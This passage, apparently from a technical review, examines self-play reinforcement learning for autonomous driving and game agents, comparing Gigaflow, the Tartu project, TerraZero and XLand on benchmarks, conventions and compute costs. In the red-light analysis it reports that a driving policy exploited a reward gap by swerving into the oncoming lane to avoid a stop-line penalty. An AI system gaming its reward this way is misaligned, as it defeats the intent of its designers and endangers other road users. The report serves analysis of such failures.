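A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia also tried reward conditioning, with the aim of eventually driving a real car in the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes two policies, one using a transformer and the other a simpler network called Deep Sets. Both learned by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, and each vehicle had random reward weights that only it could see.

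On CARLA's testing routes, the Deep Sets policy scored 30 and the transformer 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points in other ways, which the team reviewed the recordings to identify.

- Stop signs. Most such lines in Tartu mean "give way", so the team had no penalty for failing to stop at them. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, there was nobody to give way to. In 24 per cent, the car did stop for another vehicle, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on dangerously.
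- Red lights. About 84 per cent of 110 violations happened because the two simulators define the offence differently. In training, a car was penalised only for touching the line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.
- The other 16 per cent of red-light violations exploited a gap in the reward. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy pulled into the oncoming lane and drove round it.
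- Routes. The car strayed from its route in 45 per cent of the scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint.

Much of the gap on CARLA comes from a difference between the rules used in training and the rules the benchmark scores. Self-play cannot teach rules that appear in neither the reward nor the observations, so a low score doesn't mean that it failed to teach driving.

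The cars also got stuck in 17 per cent of the scenarios. In one common pattern, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. The policy failed to coordinate with an unfamiliar car, because the CARLA car has no routine for giving way and the policy waited for it to act.

The clearest example of a private convention comes from a test that Sisask and colleagues ran on their own map. They built 63 scenes in which a car on the main road and a car from a side road with a stop line would collide at a junction or roundabout if both kept a constant speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the car on the side road, which should have waited, did so in only 41 per cent of the scenes. In the other 59 per cent, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome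 in one of the 63 scenes.

The copies therefore had a reliable way of deciding who goes first, and it had almost nothing to do with the stop line. It works perfectly between copies, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and in more than half of these scenes the policy tended to go. The test can't show whether the policy would brake if the person kept coming, but the team concluded that its policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

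The car was similarly unreliable around pedestrians. When someone waited at a crossing, it stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it let them go first in 85 per cent of cases, mostly by passing behind them without stopping. The reward had no term for courtesy to pedestrians, and the simulated pedestrians walked along fixed paths whatever the car did, so the policy never had to learn what a hesitating person is likely to do.

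The car learned to follow some rules without a specific reward for doing so. In 128 scenes where it began in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning in all but one, though for left turns it often did so only one to three seconds before the turn.

The team confirmed that reward conditioning had produced different drivers. A tenth of vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one of these vehicles was involved in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with the 19 per cent or so expected if they were no more dangerous than the others. Drivers also stayed near the part of the lane that their reward favoured. Despite these differences, they still followed the private convention at junctions.

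Randomising the physics mattered as much as it did in the robotics experiments. Each vehicle had hidden steering and acceleration gains between 0.9 and 1.1 that multiplied the policy's commands. Policies trained without these random gains made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because they steered too much or too little for its cars. Gigaflow varies similar quantities but lets the policy observe them. Hiding them suits a policy that will later drive a car whose exact response nobody has measured.

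### Drivers from outside the network

Reward conditioning makes the copies behave differently, but the same network still controls them all. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds drivers that the network does not control. This simulator and training system, from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, takes its maps from real recordings, discards the recorded driving, and fills the roads with a random mixture of learned and scripted agents.

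Some scripted cars follow IDM in an assertive, cautious or ordinary mode, which can change during an episode. Others choose their path with a planner like PDM. The program also places parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks, and pedestrians who use crossings or step out between them. The learned agents have random reward weights and random vehicle dynamics, as in Gigaflow. The team says it uses this mixture to break the symmetry that arises when a policy drives only among copies of itself.

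On nuPlan's Val14, TerraZero scored 94.2, slightly above Gigaflow. InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and overtaking into oncoming traffic, is a more informative test. TerraZero scored 70.9 on it, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier entry (a rule-based planner), 42.1 for the self-play planner from BehaviorBench, and 42 for PDM. The same policy scored 71.3 on a set of 335 such scenes.

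Part of this success comes from training on conditions similar to the test's. InterPlan's traffic follows IDM, as did some of the traffic in TerraZero's training, and InterPlan's special scenes resemble the hazards that the team scripted. A defender of the argument could reasonably say that the method should work this way, with engineers listing the kinds of driver and hazard that matter and putting them into training. But the InterPlan score is little evidence of how the policy would handle drivers whom nobody thought to script. The company also ran the tests itself, and chose reward settings for each benchmark by changing the policy's inputs, without retraining.

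Wu and colleagues also tested whether policies transfer between places. They trained a separate policy on each of five map sources of very different sizes. CARLA, for example, supplied five synthetic towns, while Waymo's recordings supplied 487,000 scenes. They then tested every policy on five targets without further training. A policy's score depended on where it was tested and hardly at all on where it had trained. On Waymo's scenes, for example, a policy trained only on nuPlan's maps scored 0.733 for realism, and one trained on Waymo's maps scored 0.740.

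The team concludes that robustness comes more from the randomisation scheme than from the amount of map data. The experiment supports the claim about map data, since with this randomisation five synthetic towns did about as well as a very large library of real ones. But every policy trained with the same scheme, so the study doesn't show how the policies would have transferred with less randomisation. Each cell of the comparison also averages only about 100 scenes, and in the safety half of the study the surrounding traffic replayed recordings.

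One of TerraZero's policies drove on the left without anyone teaching it to, which the company calls emergent. As with Gigaflow's mirrored towns, the map gives the direction of each lane and the reward favours following it. The policy had learned to follow the lane directions in the map, which is more useful than learning to drive on one side.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another answer to the problem of conventions is to take them from people. The methods that do this keep the self-play and add a penalty for straying from human behaviour. In outline, they maximise

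J(π) − λ × D(π, π_human),

where π_human is a reference policy that imitates recorded drivers, D measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the reference's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is ordinary imitation. Human-Regularized PPO uses a reference trained by straightforward imitation. SPACeR uses a larger model that predicts the movements of all the traffic in a scene, and keeps the agents close to its predictions.

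Wu and colleagues compare these methods with TerraZero on the 2024 edition of WOSAC, taking the earlier methods' results from the SPACeR paper. The table gives results for vehicles, and its last column is the average distance in metres between the real path and the closest of 32 simulated ones.

| Method | Human driving used | Realism | Collision rate | Distance from real path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
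| PPO self-play | None in the reward | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 |
| Human-Regularized PPO | Reference policy | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | Reference policy | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 6.1 |
| Imitation, fine-tuned (CAT-K) | Trained on it directly | 0.766 | 6.0% | 1.5 |

TerraZero uses no human reference, but it matches SPACeR on the overall realism score and crashes far less. SPACeR's cars stay closer to the paths that people took. The two policies can still have the same score because interactions make up 45 per cent of it, and TerraZero's low collision rate helps it on that part.

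Human data made a larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists. SPACeR scored 0.729 for them, TerraZero 0.688 and plain PPO 0.648. Cars have lanes and signals that a simulator can represent, but people on foot have few written rules, so a policy plausibly has more to gain from data on how they behave. However, SPACeR used separately configured runs for vehicles and for other road users, while one TerraZero model controlled them all.

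A small amount of human data may be enough. In 2026 Cornelisse and colleagues, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used about 30 minutes of human driving as the regulariser. The lever game suggests why this could work. An agent that has played against copies of itself already knows that it must match its partner, and seeing a person pull a lever a few times would tell it which one. In driving, self-play likewise teaches the skill, and the recordings only have to show which of several workable conventions people follow. However, half an hour of driving will include many ordinary merges and junctions but few of the rare situations in which a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

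Sisask and colleagues suggest this approach for their own junctions. They could not find a general way for a program to decide whether a car had given way properly, so they could not add a reward for it. Recorded drivers give way correctly most of the time, and a policy can imitate them without anyone writing the rule down.

Under the definition in the first section, these methods depart from the argument that robust agents need no new algorithm, because the penalty changes what training maximises and the reference brings in human data. SPACeR also needs a second model alongside the one it trains. TerraZero's scripted drivers need neither the penalty nor the reference, though they still put human knowledge of traffic into the simulator.

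### What variety adds to scale

More practice makes self-play drivers more skilful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow's policy at several points in training on a blocked highway, where cars from several lanes had to merge into one. After 10⁸ steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10⁹, only those on the right got through. After 10¹⁰, the cars on the left sometimes got through too, and after 10¹¹ every car did, without incident. The policy needed 10¹² steps to handle a harder scene, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without lights. All the cars in these scenes were copies of the same policy, so these tests measure only how well it cooperates with itself.

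There is only weak evidence that more training steps alone help a policy drive among cars other than its own copies. BehaviorBench's planner had learned to drive well among its copies but still collided with IDM cars. In Tartu, the Deep Sets policy gathered about 630 years of experience and the transformer 57, yet they scored 30 and 29 on CARLA. Their networks differ, so this is not a clean test of the effect of experience.

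Varying the agents changes which partners the policy has to cope with, which extra training steps cannot do. But differences in the agents' preferences do not necessarily break up a convention. Suppose that two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't, and that each also prefers one side, with a bonus of at most 0.2 for using it. If everyone else keeps left, a driver who prefers the right gets 1 by conforming and at most 0.2 by not. Random preferences leave the convention intact unless they are strong enough to outweigh the reward for conforming. Gigaflow's range is wide enough, since it includes agents that are barely penalised for crashing. In Tartu, the reward weights made some drivers reckless, yet the copies still followed their own rule at stop lines.

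Scripted drivers are more reliable at discouraging habits that depend on the other car's cooperation. An IDM car behaves the same way whatever the network learns, so such habits will fail with it and PPO will stop reinforcing them. The drawback is that a policy may overfit to the script. Engineers can reduce that risk by mixing several scripts with varied learned agents, as TerraZero does.

For the third premise, this means that self-play supplies partners of the right skill but leaves their habits to chance. Those habits have to come from the map, the reward, scripted traffic or recordings of people. Each of these can be added without replacing PPO, and only the recordings need human driving. The methods have now been compared fairly often, but the other road users in those comparisons were programs or recordings, and recorded drivers do not react to what the policy does.

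## How much compute it takes, and what else was changed

Extra training did little to help self-play drivers cope with unfamiliar cars, but it made them far more skilful at driving among copies of themselves. The fourth premise is that people can afford the compute for this training. For tasks that take little compute to simulate, this premise is now hard to dispute. It is much less clear that the successful projects changed only the amount of experience their agents got.

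### The size of the training runs

The table compares five systems, using figures that their developers published.

| System | Simulated experience | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a block, 2018 | 100 years | 8 GPUs, 6,144 processor cores | 50 hours |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 version | Up to 200 years per agent | 16 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) per agent | 14 days |
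| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 45,000 years | 256 GPUs and 128,000 cores in June 2018 | 10 months |
| Robot hand with Rubik's cube, 2019 | 13,000 years | 64 GPUs, about 29,000 cores | Several months |
| Gigaflow, 2025 | 9,500 years | 8 GPUs | Under 10 days |

The later version of AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level, trained each agent on 32 TPUs for 44 days. Gigaflow used an eighth as many GPUs as the cube hand and gathered nearly three-quarters as much experience, but its moving rectangles are much simpler to simulate than fingers gripping a cube.

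Years of experience are only a rough measure of training, because the number of decisions in a year varies widely. Gigaflow's cars act about three times a second in training, so a year of driving is about 105 million agent steps. A car that acts ten times a second takes 316 million steps in a year. In June 2018, OpenAI reported 180 years of Dota play a day counting whole games, or 900 counting each of a team's five heroes separately.

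Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that Gigaflow simulates and learns from 4.4 billion agent steps an hour. Over ten days that comes to

4.4 billion × 240 hours ≈ 1.06 trillion steps.

The final run covered 1.6 billion km at under $5 per million km, so its 1,900 GPU-hours cost less than $8,000 at public cloud prices, or about $4.20 per GPU-hour. That price excludes the many policies the team trained to a high standard to find bugs, which it did because a very rare fault in the simulator eventually caused most of the remaining crashes. It also excludes the experiments on individual features, which took 660 GPU-hours per run, about a third as many as the final run.

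Smaller tasks need much less compute. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground in about 20 minutes on one GPU. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an engineer's attempt to repeat OpenAI's Dota work on CodeCraft, a small strategy game. The engineer estimated that CodeCraft was about 10,000 times easier than Dota, partly because a game lasts 5 minutes instead of 50 and a single processor core can simulate 100,000 frames a second. Self-play with PPO produced good players within hours on one GPU. One policy trained for 125 million steps, or 241 days of play. The project still took two years instead of the six months the engineer had hoped for, so computing time was not the main obstacle.

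### Driving on one GPU

Two more recent driving projects each used a single GPU: the Tartu project of Sisask and colleagues, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026). The step counts for Tartu below are calculated from its years of driving and its time step of a tenth of a second.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Agent steps | Years of driving |
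|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 8 A100 GPUs | Under 10 days | 1 trillion | 9,500 |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 1 B200 GPU | 8 to 10 days | About 200 billion | 630 |
| Tartu, transformer | 1 B200 GPU | 8 to 10 days | About 18 billion | 57 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 consumer GPU | 15 hours | 20 billion | 63 |

Measured in years, Gigaflow had 150 times as much experience as the 15-hour run, but it had only 50 times as many steps.

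The two Tartu policies are almost the same size, with 596,000 and 638,000 parameters, yet the transformer gathered an eleventh as much experience as the Deep Sets network in the same time. The Deep Sets network processes each nearby object once and pools the results, while the transformer compares every item with every other, which takes about 69,000 comparisons per decision with up to 63 objects and 200 pieces of road. The choice of network can therefore affect the compute needed as much as the choice of simulator.

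Simulators have also improved very quickly. Cornelisse and colleagues recall an earlier project on human-like self-play driving, whose simulator ran at 2,000 steps a second and whose training run of 140 million steps took five days. At that pace, their own 20 billion steps would have taken about two years.

### Where the time goes

Each agent step requires three kinds of computation. The simulator advances the world and computes what the agent observes, the network chooses an action (inference), and the learning update processes the step, usually several times, to adjust the network.

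Gigaflow's published rates allow a rough division. Its eight GPUs can make 7.4 million decisions a second, so a million decisions take 0.14 seconds. PPO goes over each batch three times, in groups of 256,000 steps, at eight updates a second. A million steps would therefore need

3 × 1,000,000 / 256,000 ≈ 11.7 updates, or about 1.46 seconds.

Gigaflow avoids most of this by discarding about 80 per cent of its steps before the update, a technique called advantage filtering. The table shows how many seconds a million steps take with and without filtering. The last component is the total minus the other components.

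| Cost per million agent steps | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Learning updates | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| Simulation and everything else | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.89 | 0.83 |

The remainder should be about the same in both columns, so this division is approximate, but learning took about three-quarters of the time before filtering and simulation took at most about a sixth. Once a simulator is this fast, speeding it up further saves little time unless the updates get faster too.

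It also means that Gigaflow updated the network on only about 200 billion of its trillion steps and used the other 800 billion to find those.

To keep simulation efficient, Gigaflow chooses actions for millions of agents in a single pass through their shared network. It calculates in advance what the map looks like from each metre of lane, and looks up the result during training. It also stores the state of each world instead of every agent's observations, and rebuilds the observations when it updates the network.

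### Why objects are cheap and pictures are not

Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator represent a car as a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed, and a road as a set of short segments. TerraZero, the simulator of Wu and colleagues, shows each agent at most 20 other road users and 200 pieces of road. If each took ten numbers to describe, an agent would receive at most 2,200 numbers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the computer has to calculate each one from the geometry of the scene. A large network then has to identify the cars and lanes from those numbers before it can drive.

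TerraZero runs its simulation in C on CPUs and its network on the GPU. The two share memory, so data doesn't have to be copied between them. In the company's own tests, it reached 560,000 agent steps a second with one consumer GPU, 1.3 million with one server GPU and 2.8 million with eight. If it could sustain 1.3 million, it would finish a trillion steps in about nine days on a single server GPU, which is how long Gigaflow took on eight GPUs. Eight server GPUs made TerraZero only 2.2 times as fast as one, probably because the CPUs running the simulation limited its speed.

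Wu and colleagues call TerraZero significantly faster than any existing driving simulator, and list Gigaflow at 530,000 steps a second on eight GPUs. That figure matches Gigaflow's speed before advantage filtering, which skips low-value steps. TerraZero's training also skips such steps, so the fairer comparison is with Gigaflow's filtered speed of 1.2 million steps a second. This reduces TerraZero's lead from fivefold to 2.3-fold.

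Simulators that render realistic images, such as CARLA, produce only tens of frames a second. At 50 frames a second, one copy would need over 600 years to produce a trillion frames. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise called Gigapixel, which draws cars as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. It produces about 50,000 agent steps a second on one GPU, and at 512 by 512 pixels its fastest renderer is about 1,000 times faster than the one in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator.

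Drawing the boxes soon stopped being the bottleneck. With the large networks that drive from camera images, most of the time went on running and updating the network. Even at 50,000 steps a second, a trillion steps would take one GPU about 230 days. The fourth premise therefore holds for policies that receive tidy lists of objects, but not yet for policies that learn to drive from images by reinforcement learning alone.

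### What more experience buys

Gigaflow's merging tests give some idea of how much training each further skill takes. The blocked highway took 10¹¹ steps to master, or about 23 hours of training costing at most about $800. The three-way merge took the full trillion steps, or roughly nine more days and another $7,200. Gigaflow's scores on all three public benchmarks levelled off during the run, so at least some of the later training went into skills that the benchmarks barely measure.

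Distance driven is a misleading measure of this progress because the policy covered more ground per step as it learned to drive. It had driven about 3 million km after 10¹⁰ steps, 90 million km after 10¹¹ and 1.6 billion km after 10¹², so distance grew 530-fold while the number of steps grew 100-fold.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured progress by compute because scores are a poor unit. Going from 10 to 20 per cent of games won may take far less training than going from 89 to 99. They rated each policy by its "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of compute with which a network of any size could reach the same score. Across several environments, intrinsic performance followed a power law in network size and number of steps, which implies that the best network size grows with the compute budget. In a simple test task,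 making the agent plan over a longer horizon mostly multiplied the compute needed and hardly changed the exponent.

Engineers can use these laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training steps. The laws don't show whether a tenfold larger budget is worthwhile, because they measure performance itself as an amount of compute. They also describe performance only on the training task, and performance elsewhere can follow a different curve. BehaviorBench's planner, for example, still collided with unfamiliar cars after 10¹¹ steps.

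Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found similarly predictable scaling in value-based algorithms, which reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each update as PPO does. They could predict from small runs how much data and compute larger runs would need. So PPO is not the only algorithm that scales predictably, and its success at scale does not show that it needs the least compute.

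Sisask and colleagues used networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's because smaller networks trained faster and early experiments showed little benefit from larger ones. That was reasonable for one GPU, but if the best network size grows with the compute budget, a small project's early experiments can miss a benefit that appears only later.

### What changed besides scale

A project uses a new algorithm if it alters the learning rule, as defined in the first section. The table shows which of the main changes made alongside scaling up meet this definition.

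| System | Change | Does it alter the learning rule? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Surgery on the network during training | No, this is engineering |
| OpenAI Five | Hand-made rewards and scripted decisions | No, but they make the task easier |
| Gigaflow | Automated search for training settings | No, this is tuning |
| CodeCraft | A critic that sees the whole map | Not the policy's update, but the critic gets extra information |
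| Gigaflow | Advantage filtering | Yes, slightly |
| TerraZero | Prioritised sampling | Yes, slightly |
| TerraZero | Rescaled targets for the critic (PopArt) | Arguably |
| TerraZero | Correction for outdated experience (V-trace) | Yes |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Penalty for straying from human driving | Yes, it changes the objective |
| Gigapixel | Imitation of a trained teacher | Yes, it replaces reinforcement learning for the final policy |

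Berner and colleagues used a method they called "surgery" to keep OpenAI Five's trained network when the game or the network's design changed. If a new version of Dota added something to observe, they added inputs whose weights were initially zero. The enlarged network then behaved exactly as before, and training could continue. They performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months.

OpenAI then tested whether surgery had been necessary by training a second network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the compute, 150 petaflop/s-days against 770. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Rerun beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. Surgery was therefore a convenience for a team that kept changing the design, and much of OpenAI Five's ten months of training was due to developing the system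 while training it.

The hand-made rewards did more of the work. OpenAI Five earned points for things like gold, kills and damage to buildings, and the team mixed each hero's own points with the average for its side:

reward = (1 − τ) × own points + τ × team average.

The developers raised τ during training, so heroes first learned to look after themselves and later to make sacrifices for the team. Simple scripts made some decisions, such as which items to buy. These aids don't change PPO's update, but they build in human knowledge about Dota, so it would be wrong to say that scale alone solved the game.

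#### Filtering and reweighting experience

Advantage filtering is a closer case. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the critic predicted, and the action's contribution to PPO's policy gradient is proportional to it. Most driving is uneventful, so the critic predicts it accurately and the advantages are near zero. Gigaflow handles each batch as follows.

1. Estimate the advantage of every step.
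2. Find the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring its sign, and update a running average of these maxima.
3. Discard every step whose advantage, ignoring its sign, is below 1 per cent of that average.
4. Run PPO on the rest.

Filtering more than doubled the speed of training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues were surprised to find that it also improved the finished policy, so it was more than an engineering change. Without filtering, scores on one CARLA benchmark levelled off substantially lower, and cars failed to reach up to 5 per cent of their goals in time.

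The filtered version's gain could come from a better learning rule or from more steps, because both versions had the same 660 GPU-hours and the filtered one gathered more experience in that time. Gigaflow also reduces the size of its updates towards zero over a run, which would make any policy level off near the end, whether or not it had more to learn.

TerraZero selects experience in a subtler way. It divides the experience into segments and draws segment i with probability proportional to

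(the sum of its advantages, ignoring signs)^α,

then multiplies its effect on the update by

(N × pᵢ)^(−β),

where N is the number of segments and pᵢ the probability of drawing segment i. Suppose there are two segments with total advantages of 9 and 1, and α and β are both 1. The program draws the first 90 per cent of the time with a weight of 0.56, and the second 10 per cent of the time with a weight of 5. On average each then contributes equally, as it would under ordinary sampling. TerraZero starts with a smaller β and raises it, so early training leans towards surprising events and later training corrects for this. Gigaflow's filter has no such correction.

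When a batch is reused, the policy differs after the first few updates from the one that collected the experience, and V-trace corrects for this. If the policy now takes an action half as often, V-trace gives what followed that action about half the weight. It caps the weights so that actions that have become much more likely don't dominate. PopArt handles returns that vary enormously between scenarios. It trains the critic on returns normalised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adjusts the critic's last layer whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, so that its predictions on the original scale stay the same.

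Wu and colleagues justify combining the three techniques by the speed of their simulator. Because it generates experience so quickly, they argue, it makes sense to discard low-value steps and use the saved compute for better updates. All three techniques come from earlier research, and Gigaflow scored within half a point of TerraZero on nuPlan's Val14 without V-trace or PopArt. The techniques look more like refinements of PPO than the reason it succeeded.

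The Tartu project comes closest to testing unmodified PPO, because it used the default training loop of PufferDrive, an open driving simulator. Its policies did much worse than Gigaflow's on CARLA. But they also had less experience, smaller networks, a different map and different stop-sign rules, so the result is little evidence of how much the missing refinements matter.

The claim of "no new algorithms" is therefore false if it means using the 2017 version of PPO unchanged. The weaker claim that none of these projects needed a fundamentally different way of learning fits OpenAI Five, Gigaflow and TerraZero well.

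#### Changes that scale did not replace

The penalty used by Cornelisse and colleagues is harder to describe as just a refinement. They trained one policy by self-play with a simple reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road, and trained others with the same reward plus the penalty. Among replayed human traffic, the policy without the penalty caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of scenes, and a version with the penalty and 30 minutes of human recordings did so in 0.7 per cent. Both were trained for 20 billion steps, so the difference came from the objective and the human data. However, the policy without the penalty also lacked Gigaflow's detailed reward and randomisation, so the result doesn't show that a penalty would help as much on top of those.

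Penalties can also restrict scale. SPACeR's large reference model was so expensive to run that training stopped at a billion steps.

Rowe and colleagues changed the algorithm because they did not have enough compute. They first trained a small teacher with PPO for 25 billion steps on lists of objects, following Gigaflow's recipe, then used it to train a student that saw only images. The student drove every car, and at each moment the program ran the teacher forward from the same situation and trained the student to copy what the teacher did. This method, known as DAgger, gives the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which copying recordings does not.

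With a small image network, the student passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning from pixels. That comparison excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, which would take eight GPUs less than six hours at Gigaflow's speed. With a larger network, the student's score kept rising as it gained experience, while a policy that copied recorded driving stopped improving at around 100 million steps. Scale still helped, but PPO trained the teacher on lists of objects, and a different learning rule transferred the teacher's skill to the student, which drove from images.

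## Where the simulators and the rewards come from

The systems in the earlier sections learned in simulators that were fairly easy to build. Dota and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and Gigaflow's engineers could reduce traffic to moving rectangles. The fifth premise requires other tasks to have a fast simulator and a reward that a program can compute. For a job like tidying a stranger's kitchen, engineers have no simulator that covers the likely conditions, and no simple program can check whether the kitchen is tidy. The argument therefore depends on whether people can produce simulators and rewards in large numbers.

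### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a lack of suitable environments may hold back the development of generally intelligent AI, even if computing power and algorithms keep improving. Training changes a network in small steps that raise its score. An environment is therefore suitable if a generally intelligent network would score much higher there than a narrow one, and if small improvements lead from one to the other. According to the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments meet both conditions. According to the "hard paths" hypothesis, few do, and most networks get stuck with narrow skills.

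Ngo was uncertain which hypothesis is true but thought the history of AI gave some support to the hard paths hypothesis. Researchers had expected that a program would need general intelligence to master chess, Go or StarCraft. Programs mastered all three without it, because training rewards only success at the task.

Human evolution seems to suggest that there are easy paths to intelligence, since nobody designed the environment that made people intelligent. Ngo considered this weak evidence, because only an intelligent species could ask the question, however unlikely its evolution was. Our ancestors lived in large groups, ate cooked meat, had long childhoods and could handle tools. If intelligence needed all of these, designers would find it hard to reproduce the combination.

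Critics objected that researchers were not short of environments. They argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator, and that agents still did badly on many existing games. Ngo replied that this was little evidence of how much better environments might achieve. The critics also cited Procgen, arguing that too little variety was not the cause of low scores there. Variety did matter, since PPO generalised well on Procgen once Cobbe and colleagues trained it on enough levels. But a program can easily generate more levels, so the critics were right that a lack of better environments was not holding researchers back there.

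Other critics thought that a better network could learn to reason from the same data. GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, already showed a wide range of abilities, and Ngo agreed that this made the environment seem less important than he had thought. Text turned out to be a very rich environment, but developers have since needed others too, and have widely used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach language models to reason at length.

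The argument about robust agents does not require general intelligence, but Ngo's point about feedback still applies, because training does not reward an agent for doing well on tasks that its environments leave out.

### Generating tasks in bulk with XLand

DeepMind tried to get round this problem by generating a huge range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground in which a program assembles each task from three parts.

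- The world. The program builds a landscape from tiles and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours.
- The game. Each player gets a goal that combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.
- The other players. Other agents, including earlier versions of the learner, control them.

The simulator tracks where everything is, so it can check any such goal at every step. An agent earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute episode. Hide and seek, for example, needs only a goal of seeing the other player and a goal of staying out of sight.

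The final agent played about 700,000 different games in training. For testing, the team set aside 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven kinds of co-player, and kept similar worlds and games out of training. The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag. The agent scored at least one point in 95 per cent of the generated test tasks, and the team found that the rest were impossible even for a person. One point out of 900 is weak evidence of skill, but the agent also averaged 585 points on the handwritten tasks.

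Training this agent required more than random sampling of tasks. Before training on a task, the program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a random policy. It kept the task only if the agent clearly beat the random policy but had not yet mastered the task. When the team removed this filter later in training, the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent. Early in training, the team also encouraged exploration by rewarding agents for meeting a goal and then for undoing it. Without the filter and this extra reward, agents learned nothing useful. The filter only chooses tasks, but the extra reward changes the objective. The team also used a purpose-built network and trained each generation of agents partly to imitate the last.

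The agents sometimes coped with conditions that training could not produce. One handwritten world had no ramp to an upper floor, although every training world had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and climbed it. In another task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm. It fell in and could not get out, because no training world had contained a place without an exit. Agents also failed when they had to build several ramps in a row or lure another player to a particular spot. The agent learned the luring task after another 100 million steps of practice on it, which took about half an hour.

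DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended the system in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Objects could now react with one another, so that bringing two together might make both vanish and a third appear. The program hid some of these rules, and the agent had to discover them over several attempts at the same task, keeping its memory between attempts. Agents trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially if their networks were large.

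The team tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and its scores rose with more attempts on over 80 per cent of them. On 30 handwritten tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not, including one that required using one object to push another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand, so adding billions of tasks from the same generator does little to supply it. Selecting tasks near the limit of the agent's ability helped far more than uniform sampling, as robust level replay did in mazes.

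### Simulators learned from recordings

XLand's simulator is a game engine, and its designers had to write every object and rule into it. A learned simulator, or world model, is a network that predicts what happens next when an agent acts. Engineers train it on recordings, then train the policy on its predictions.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this method to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game about mining and building. Their data was 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

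1. Train a network to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. Teach the same network to imitate the players and to predict when they complete a task.
3. Let the policy practise inside the predicted game by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier, imitative behaviour.

The policy never played the real game during training. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An imitation agent built on a pretrained vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice inside the learned game therefore improved on imitation, especially for the hardest items. The earlier Dreamer agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned by playing the real game, and all of them found diamonds within 100 million steps.

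A person playing inside the version of Minecraft that Dreamer 4's model predicts could complete 14 of 16 simple tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But the model keeps only 9.6 seconds of the past, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. It was also slow, at about 21 frames a second on one GPU in interactive use.

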